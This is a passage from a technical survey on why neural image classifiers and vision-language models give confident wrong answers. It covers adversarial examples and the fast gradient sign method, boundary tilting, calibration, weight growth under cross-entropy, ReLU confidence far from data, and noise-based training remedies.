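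The explanation closest to the SGD hypothesis is in Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. Suppose the question is about a banana's colour, and the answer is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise. Ignoring the image then raises the average loss by only about 0.20, compared with 0.69 if the two answers were equally common. When the difference is small, Ahmed and colleagues argue, the loss barely separates a model that uses the image from one that ignores it, and "the implicit bias of the optimiser decides between them".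 Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss does not directly constrain the model's answers to them.

This closely resembles the claim that SGD converges to a bad solution when many solutions fit the data. But it does not depend on surplus parameters, because the formula assumes unlimited data and more examples of the same kind would not help. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare training algorithms, so they have not tested the role they attribute to implicit bias.

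They tested changes to the loss and the training examples. They first trained models to match questions with the right images, then added examples with blank or wrong images, where the correct answer was to refuse. Across ten models, some trained with several random seeds, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. But the training also made models sometimes refuse to answer questions about valid images. For four seeds of one model, the refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

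## 2013–2019: overfitting or too much linearity?

Researchers knew of a related error before fooling images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would alter the label. The search lowered the loss for a chosen wrong label while penalising the size of the change. It produced images that looked unchanged to people but that AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples.

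People still see the right object in an adversarial example, unlike in a fooling image. Researchers soon applied the same explanations to errors on both kinds of image, which led them to test how very small models respond to noise.

### Rare pockets or broad regions?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers do among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the idea with a program that sorts numbers into positive and negative but misclassifies every rational number and no others. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the program passes random tests, even though there are rational numbers it misclassifies arbitrarily close to each test number.

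A network would have to be extremely irregular to contain such pockets. Early accounts therefore attributed them to the strong non-linearity of deep networks and to overfitting, which made surplus parameters seem a likely cause. But Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear softmax classifier had adversarial examples too, and that many examples made for one network also fooled networks trained with other settings or on entirely different images. They concluded that overfitting could not be the whole cause.

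In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested whether adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets by adding random noise to them. They made 125 examples for each of three classifiers and tried 100 noise samples on each example at every noise level. If the pockets were narrow, a little noise should remove the wrong labels. Removing all of them took noise much stronger than the original change, so the regions are broad.

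### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks make these errors because they are too linear. Take one logit of a linear classifier and change every input by at most ε. The most damaging change moves each input by exactly ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that every input pushes the logit the same way. The total change is

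ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The logit then moves by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.903. In a two-class model this multiplies the odds by exp(5.903), or about 366, which raises the probability of a class from 50% to 99.7%.

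Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically move the logit by only ε·m·√n, which is 0.015 here, and alter the odds by about 1.5%. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers in general are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √n. This explains how a classifier's label can survive visible random noise but change after an invisible adversarial change.

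For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this gradient once and takes one step:

x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, changing each pixel by ε = 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper took the attack's success as evidence that networks are nearly linear around real images, because a single gradient would be a poor guide if the network's output curved sharply over that distance. Designers had chosen ReLU and maxout units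 partly because nearly linear networks are easy to train.

But the formula overstates the effect of image size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs. Training normally starts from weights of about 1/√n, which keeps activations at a steady scale, so the change in the logit grows with √n. In the example above, such weights would be about 0.0026 and the logit would move by 1.5 instead of 5.9. They proved that this √n growth holds at the start of training for nearly all common designs, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

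### Noise images and small models

If linearity is the cause, a small linear model should also make confident errors on noise. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images for the MNIST models and 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 model, drawing each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

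| Model | Trained on | Noise images accepted | Average confidence on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate yes/no outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0% | – |

Softmax regression accepted most of the noise even though it has too few parameters to fit all the training digits, so this error does not require surplus parameters. Its average confidence on the noise was well below the 99% seen for many fooling images, but stronger noise would raise it by enlarging the differences between the logits.

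SGD's selection among solutions cannot explain much of this result either. The loss of softmax regression is convex (bowl-shaped), and no weights fit every digit, so there is essentially one best solution. The exception is the weights for pixels that are black in every training image. Training leaves these weights at their starting values, but they affect the output when the input is noise.

A radial-basis network is also a small model, but its score for a class is high only near a stored central point and fades with distance in every direction. It classified no noise as a digit. On digits altered by FGSM it was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. The shape of the two small models' functions mattered far more than how few parameters they had. However, the radial-basis network generalises poorly to digits that differ from its central points.

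The maxout network did worse than softmax regression, so surplus parameters might still aggravate the problem. But the two models differ in depth and type of unit as well as size. The output layer also matters, since giving the maxout network ten separate outputs, which can all be low at once, reduced its error rate from 98.35% to 68% with practically the same number of parameters.

These inputs also differ from television static because half of their values are negative and about a sixth are above 1, so no camera could record them. The experiment therefore shows what happens outside the range of real images, and the rate could differ for static within that range.

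Fooling images for a chosen class were also easy to make. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise towards that class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered the long evolutionary searches of 2014 unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They trained a maxout network to reject all the random noise without losing accuracy on digits, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

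### Agreement between models

The linear view may also explain why different networks make the same errors. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained in the usual ways all resemble the linear classifier for the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression model and a radial-basis network. When these models were also wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial-basis network did so 54.3% of the time.

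The gap supports their proposal, but 54.3% is also far above the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. They attribute this to a linear component in the radial-basis network's behaviour. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so any two classifiers would tend to confuse a 4 with a 9.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the errors were quirks of individual training runs, which averaging should remove. The test combined the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained with different starting weights and different random batches. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples made to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9% of examples made to fool only one of them. Randomness in SGD therefore explains little of the error. The result doesn't rule out a bias common to all SGD runs, and neither did the earlier finding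 that pairs of networks agreed on the labels of fooling images.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models would discount unfamiliar inputs. In a further test, a generative model with an error rate of 0.88% on normal digits misclassified 97.5% of the altered ones. This doesn't settle their hypothesis, because the test measured how the model labelled the altered digits, not whether it rated them as improbable.

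### Models that SGD could not train

Radial-basis networks resist both errors, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions of them, as well as other models with strongly curved responses. Every model curved enough to resist adversarial changes had a high training error when trained with SGD. They suspected a trade-off in which "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and hoped that better training algorithms would remove it.

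Here SGD found no good fit at all, which gives designers a reason to use nearly linear networks. This is a different complaint from the claim that SGD picks a bad solution among many that fit. The remark is informal, with no figures for the failed models.

Other results in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggest that SGD can find better weights in an ordinary network when the loss rewards them. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the current network, cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network had 1,600 units per layer, up from 240, so a large number of parameters did not prevent the improvement. Training on inputs with random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But the adversarially trained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong, and FGSM is a weak attack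 by later standards.

### Linear models without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin objected that the formula ε·m·n leaves out the size of the original score. If the score grows in proportion to the image, the same change per pixel is no more likely to change the classification. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again after enlarging the digits to 200 × 200. The number of inputs rose more than fiftyfold, but the change per pixel needed to fool the classifier stayed about the same.

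Whether the score grows as fast as the adversarial change depends on how the weights match the image. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, so their contributions add up and the score grows with n. With random weights, the contributions partly cancel and the score grows only with √n, while the adversarial change grows with n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem covers random weights. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training but disappeared with strong enough regularisation (penalties that discourage steep or complicated solutions).

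Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Changing its prediction requires shifting the right half past mid-grey, which people can see. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

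Fawzi and colleagues accepted that linear classifiers are fragile but attributed this to their lack of flexibility. In their example, images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and all pixels are very slightly brighter in the vertical class. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's direction, so it relies on total brightness. It classifies every image correctly, but an imperceptible dimming changes its answer. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction because it can combine pairs of pixels, and changing its answer requires visibly altering the line. In this example, the model with more parameters is more robust, contrary to what the overparameterisation explanation predicts.

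### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation returns to overfitting. Images vary a lot in some directions of image space and very little in others. Tilting a classifier's boundary towards a direction of low variation brings it close to the data but changes few labels, because few images lie far enough along that direction to cross the boundary.

Suppose that the images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of images, so test accuracy would barely change. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six.

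To see what causes tilting, they replaced 5% of the images in the half-black, half-white problem with pure noise. With regularisation, the support vector machine made some training errors, and its weights stayed within about 3° of the direction joining the two class averages. Without regularisation, it fitted every noise image by using tiny chance differences, and its weights turned by about 87°. The changes needed to make it misclassify an image became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks on ImageNet.

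With real digits too, the angle rose from about 4° to 83° as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation in seven steps, and test error was lowest in between. All seven classifiers had the same 785 parameters, so they differed because of the rule for choosing the weights. But that rule was an explicit penalty, not an implicit bias of SGD. The penalty also stopped working after a standard rescaling of the inputs that magnifies directions of low variation. One rescaled classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it.

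They suggested that deep networks tilt in a similar, non-linear way because they overfit, and noted that such networks usually have more parameters than training images. They did not test this on a deep network. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Is a network linear between an image and its adversarial version?

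A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of image space and changes slope where a unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. They applied it to lines from test images to versions that FGSM had altered enough to change the predicted label.

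The lines crossed many linear regions. In one set of normally trained networks, a line in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. These crossings would not matter if the gradient stayed nearly the same, so the researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of over 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

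Their result rules out the claim that these networks are close to linear over the whole distance. The first gradient is still useful, since one step along its signs changed the label of every image they examined. The result also helps explain conflicting findings about which models are more fragile. FGSM fooled softmax regression more often than the maxout network, but Tabacof and Valle searched for the smallest successful change and found that a linear classifier seemed more robust than a deep one. FGSM is the best possible attack of its size on a two-class linear model, but a search that takes many steps can do better on a curved network.

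### What survives of the linear view

Linearity is probably not harmful in itself, because robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance in networks trained to resist attacks. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from linearity about a hundred times smaller in robust models than in a standard one. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, also found robust networks almost linear over the distance to a typical adversarial example, though less so in adversarial directions than in random ones. They did not measure ordinary networks, so their result does not contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur's.

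The older view persists in some recent work. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM as a measure of how linear a network is. Robust networks are a counterexample because they are more linear, yet their accuracy drops less.

The steepness of the function is a better candidate explanation. For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore states that small adversarial changes exist when the score is small relative to that length. A linear function with a gentle slope is safe. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability closely followed the average size of a network's gradients, and penalising large gradients gave some protection even against multi-step attacks. The slope at the image therefore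 predicts much of the vulnerability, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves a related result for untrained networks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found much smaller gradients on training images than on test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks may return to the steep slopes they had with their random starting weights. This explanation agrees with the first step of the overparameterisation hypothesis, in which training determines a network's behaviour only near the training images.

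Linearity has held up better as an explanation of confident predictions on noise than as an explanation of adversarial examples. The explanation for noise requires only that a network's logits keep growing in most directions far from the data, which later work proved for ReLU networks. It doesn't require the network to be nearly linear around a photograph.

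## 2017–2019: why confidence grows without limit

The overparameterisation hypothesis does not explain why a network labels static "cat" with 99% confidence, even if it explains the label, because larger logits can raise the confidence without changing the label. Work from 2017 onwards traced the high confidence to the training loss, which rewards ever larger logits, and to the shape of ReLU networks, whose logits keep growing far from the data.

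### Calibration on ordinary test images

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted test images into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps:

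ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 60% confidence and 55% accuracy. The ECE is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, a five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 4.85% and a 110-layer ResNet one of 16.53%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues then varied one property at a time. A ResNet's ECE grew substantially as they added layers or, in a 14-layer version, widened them. It also grew when they weakened the weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. They did not claim to have shown that any of these changes caused the miscalibration.

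Late in one training run, a ResNet's test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy loss on the same test images rose. The network was classifying more images correctly but becoming more confident in its mistakes.

The best correction tested was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T chosen on held-out images. It cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Dividing by one number removed most of the error, so the main fault was that the logits were too large overall.

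### How the loss lengthens the weights

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explains how logits become too large. A linear classifier with two classes and weight vector w gives an input x the score s = w·x, with the sign chosen so that a positive score favours the correct class. The probability of the correct class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)).

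Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector w gives every training example a positive score. Doubling w doubles every score and so lowers the loss on every example. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no best weight vector, and gradient descent can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger.

The growth slows down, however. With one weight w and one training example, x = 1, the gradient of the loss is −1 / (1 + exp(w)), which is close to −exp(−w) once w is large. Each step therefore adds about η exp(−w) to the weight, and

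dw/dt ≈ η exp(−w), so w ≈ log(ηt)

With a step size of 1, the weight takes about 150 steps to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. Soudry and colleagues proved that the general case follows the same law:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is fixed, and for almost all separable datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The remainder therefore becomes negligible beside log t, and the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin while their length keeps growing.

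Lengthening the weights scales the score of every input. If an unfamiliar image has a score of 1, the classifier is 73% confident about it. Weights five times longer in the same direction raise that to 99.3%, and weights ten times longer raise it to 99.995%. The predicted label stays the same, and the classifier has learned nothing about the image.

In a deep network, small changes in the weights can have large effects because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. In a ten-layer ReLU network without constants or normalisation, making the weights of every layer 10% longer multiplies the logits by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

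| Passes through the data | Length of weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

On the validation images, which play no part in the weight updates, the error kept falling while the loss rose, as Guo and colleagues had seen. The error fell because the direction of the weights was still improving, and the loss rose because each remaining mistake adds more to it as the scores grow. But longer weights need not worsen calibration everywhere. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that higher confidence reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin where a network was underconfident.

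On separable data, any algorithm that drives the cross-entropy loss towards zero must lengthen the weights, so this growth is not specific to SGD. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum or random batches to gradient descent made no qualitative difference. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different direction but also reached zero training error.

Surplus parameters contribute more directly, because they make data separable. A linear model with at least as many weights as training examples can almost always separate the examples, even if the labels are random. But easy data are separable with few parameters too, and the weights then grow in the same way.

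### Early stopping and weight decay

If growing weights cause the overconfidence, stopping their growth should reduce it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved this for a linear model with more weights than examples in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their labels are partly random, so a correct classifier should often be unsure. But the extra weights make the training data separable, and gradient descent starts to make the weights larger.

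If training runs forever, the calibration error never falls below a fixed positive amount and the loss on new data grows without limit. If training stops at the right moment, the calibration error shrinks to zero as the number of examples increases. Both cases have surplus parameters and the same update rule, so neither the parameters nor the rule makes overconfidence inevitable. But the stopping point in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest can also reduce accuracy. In Soudry and colleagues' run, the loss was lower after 50 passes than at any later point in the table, but the error was still 12.4%.

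Weight decay has a similar effect. It adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which gives the loss a minimum at a finite ‖w‖. Wu and colleagues proved that, for convex losses like this one, stopping after t steps resembles weight decay with λ = 1/(ηt). The weight vectors from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45°, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other.

In the one-weight example, the weight stops growing where the pull of the penalty, λw, equals the push from the loss, 1 / (1 + exp(w)). For λ = 0.0005, a common setting, the weight stops at about 5.8, where the confidence is 99.7%. For λ = 0.1, it stops at about 1.6, where the confidence is 84%. Weight decay therefore caps the confidence, but the cap can be very high. A setting chosen for accuracy may also be too weak for good calibration. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they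 strengthened the weight decay well beyond the point of best accuracy.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked a network's logits during training on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005. The average size of the logits kept rising despite the weight decay. It also rose for photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset the network never saw in training.

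They then removed the reward for size by dividing the logits by their own length inside the loss:

loss = −log softmax_y( z / (τ‖z‖) )

Here z is the list of logits, y is the correct class and τ is a constant. Scaling up all the logits together no longer lowers this loss, so training can reduce it only by changing their relative sizes. In one comparison, a network trained with the usual loss was 100% confident about both a CIFAR-10 image and an unfamiliar image. With the new loss, confidence was 66% for the CIFAR-10 image and 14% for the unfamiliar one.

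Part of that drop came from lower confidence overall, but the new loss also separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed. The new loss cut the share of house-number images that also passed from 50.33% to 8.03%. Both losses were used with the same network design and SGD, and the new one did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

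### Does overconfidence require surplus parameters?

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when there are far more examples than weights and the labels are generated by a logistic model. With d weights and n examples, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

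The fitted weights partly follow chance patterns in the sample. These patterns add to the scores of new examples but carry no information about their labels, so the formula assigns too much confidence to a score of a given size. The choice of algorithm doesn't matter here because the loss has a single lowest point.

Overconfidence also depends on the parameter count through the ratio d/n, so doubling the number of weights for the same data roughly doubles the overconfidence. Bai and colleagues' result refutes the claim that overconfidence needs surplus parameters, but it supports the weaker claim that more parameters can make it worse.

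In deep networks the relation with size is less regular. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports that the ECE of one family of small convolutional networks rose with size, from 0.013 at 22,000 parameters to a peak of 0.110 at 1.2 million, and then fell. The smallest network was right only 42% of the time and had an average confidence of 42.5%, so its low ECE may just reflect low confidence on all inputs. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) notes two other weaknesses of the ECE, that it depends on the number of bins and that it considers only the top class.

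*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones, including a ResNet and the transformer ViT-B/16, and found that the recent models were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT-B/16 (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT-B/16.

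When Hekler and colleagues degraded the images with noise, blur or fog, accuracy fell faster than confidence in all the models. The older models became more overconfident, whereas the recent ones became better calibrated because they had started out underconfident. Temperature scaling could then make calibration worse, and at the two highest levels of degradation it increased EVA's expected calibration error.

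Further training on skin images restored the usual pattern, in which calibration worsens as errors increase. Hekler and colleagues therefore suspect that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from the training, especially the very large image collections used to pretrain recent models, rather than from the architecture. They did not separate the possible causes. Still, Guo and colleagues' finding that larger and more accurate networks are more overconfident no longer holds generally for image classifiers. *MVC-Bench* (2026) also found no fixed relation between accuracy and calibration in medical vision-language models. Larger size does not reliably prevent overconfidence either. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stayed close to 100% confident after one kind of fine-tuning.

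Good calibration on photographs does not protect a network from fooling images. ViT-B/16 was fairly well calibrated on ImageNet, yet Gupta and colleagues found static that fooled the same design with a median confidence of 95% after only 8,000 tries. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on images that have a correct label, so it does not cover static, which has no correct label.

### Why ReLU networks are certain far from the data

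Confidence can also rise while the weights stay fixed, if the input moves far enough from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, the confidence of a ReLU network on αx approaches 100% as the number α increases. For an image, multiplying by α means making it brighter, eventually far beyond white. The proof has four steps:

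1. The regions within which a ReLU network is linear are finite in number and convex, so each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and come back, because the region would also contain the stretch in between. It therefore visits each region at most once and, since their number is finite, eventually enters a last region and stays there.
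3. In that region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls away from all the others at a steady rate.
4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one gap for each of the other classes. All the gaps grow without limit, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose there are ten classes and the winning logit gains 0.5 on each of the others whenever α increases by 1. If all the constants aₖ are equal, the confidence is 15.5% at α = 1, 94.3% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

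The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same vₖ in the last region, a condition that a trained network is very likely to meet. It holds for any number of parameters and any training algorithm, so it applies equally to softmax regression, where the whole space is one region, and to a network with random weights. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by T only means that α must be T times larger. The result depends on the shape of the function, and Hein and colleagues proved that radial-basis networks instead approach equal probabilities for all classes.

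To be undecided about inputs far from its training data, a ReLU network would have to give all classes equal probability. This would require all the logits to grow at exactly the same rate, and ordinary training does nothing to bring that about.

### Images within the normal range

Real pixel values cannot exceed a maximum, usually written as 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied each image of uniform random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN.

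They then clipped the scaled images to the normal range by setting every value above 1 to 1. The networks were still more than 95% confident on most images, ranging from 98.7% of them for MNIST to 99.9% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Bounding the pixel values therefore does not prevent the problem, but these images are extreme. At α = 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed 1, so the clipped image is mostly white with scattered coloured dots.

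Less extreme noise produced lower confidence. Hein and colleagues also made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. Average confidence on these images was 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and 46.3% for the MNIST network. They had trained both networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting, but this did not prevent high confidence on noise.

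### Training for low confidence on noise

Since rescaling the outputs cannot solve the problem, Hein and colleagues changed the training objective. They considered adding a generative model to recognise unfamiliar inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest, but recent reports had found that such models can rate unfamiliar images as highly probable. Instead they filled half of each training batch with noise images and added a second term to the loss:

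loss = cross-entropy on labelled images + average of log(largest class probability) on noise

The second term is lowest when the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. In a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), a 40-step gradient search starts from each noise image and changes every pixel value by up to 0.3 to find the most confident prediction nearby. Training then lowers the confidence there. At test time, a 200-step search of the same kind produced images called adversarial noise.

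The table gives the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. All rows except the first show average confidence.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on CIFAR-10 test images | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
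| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on noise alone lowered the network's confidence on noise, but a search could still find inputs that it classified confidently, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with their maxout network. ACET lowered the confidence on adversarial noise from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10%, and the network classified photographs at least as well as before. On the other three datasets, the test error changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

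The improvement extended to house numbers and partly to adversarial examples, neither of which was in the training data. It did not extend to CIFAR-100 photographs, where the network's confidence remained at 76% even though it had not learned their classes. The remedy therefore lowers a network's confidence on noise and some other images, but not on unfamiliar objects in general.

The theorem still applies to the retrained networks, but it takes more extreme inputs to make them highly confident. For CIFAR-10, the median α for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After Hein and colleagues brought the scaled noise back into the normal range, the share of images with more than 95% confidence was 3.4%, down from 99.9%. Retraining was less effective for SVHN, where the share was still 50.2%.

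These results count against the strong form of both claims in the overparameterisation hypothesis. The CIFAR-10 network had the same surplus of parameters in all three columns of the table, so the surplus does not force high confidence on noise. The optimiser was also the same, SGD with momentum, and it found weights that give low confidence on noise once the loss rewarded them.

A weaker form of the hypothesis is still possible, that the surplus parameters permit confident settings but do not force training to end at one. The ACET network shows that the same architecture has settings that give low confidence on noise and are just as accurate on photographs, yet ordinary training ended at a setting that gave very high confidence on adversarial noise. The weaker hypothesis would also predict that adding noise to the objective helps, because it rules out some of the settings previously allowed.

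But the experiment doesn't show that SGD is the reason ordinary training ends at a confident setting. Testing that would require keeping the ordinary loss and changing the algorithm. Hein and colleagues trained their MNIST network with Adam instead of SGD, and after ordinary training it was also 100% confident about adversarial noise. This is only weak evidence that changing the optimiser would not be enough to prevent this confidence, because the MNIST network differs from the CIFAR-10 network in data and design as well.

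## 2018–2026: explanations from the data and from high dimension

From 2018, researchers proposed two alternatives to the explanations based on surplus parameters and SGD. The first is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the classifier. The second is that networks rely on patterns that really predict the labels but that people can't see. Both were developed to explain adversarial examples, so they apply less directly to fooling images and hallucinated features.

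### Concentration of measure

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a random point is equally likely to be at any height from −1 to 1 relative to the equator. When the number of dimensions n is large, the height roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the axis. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

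Now suppose that a classifier gives half of the sphere one label and half another. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a classical result about how much of the sphere lies within a distance ε of either half. The share is at least

1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

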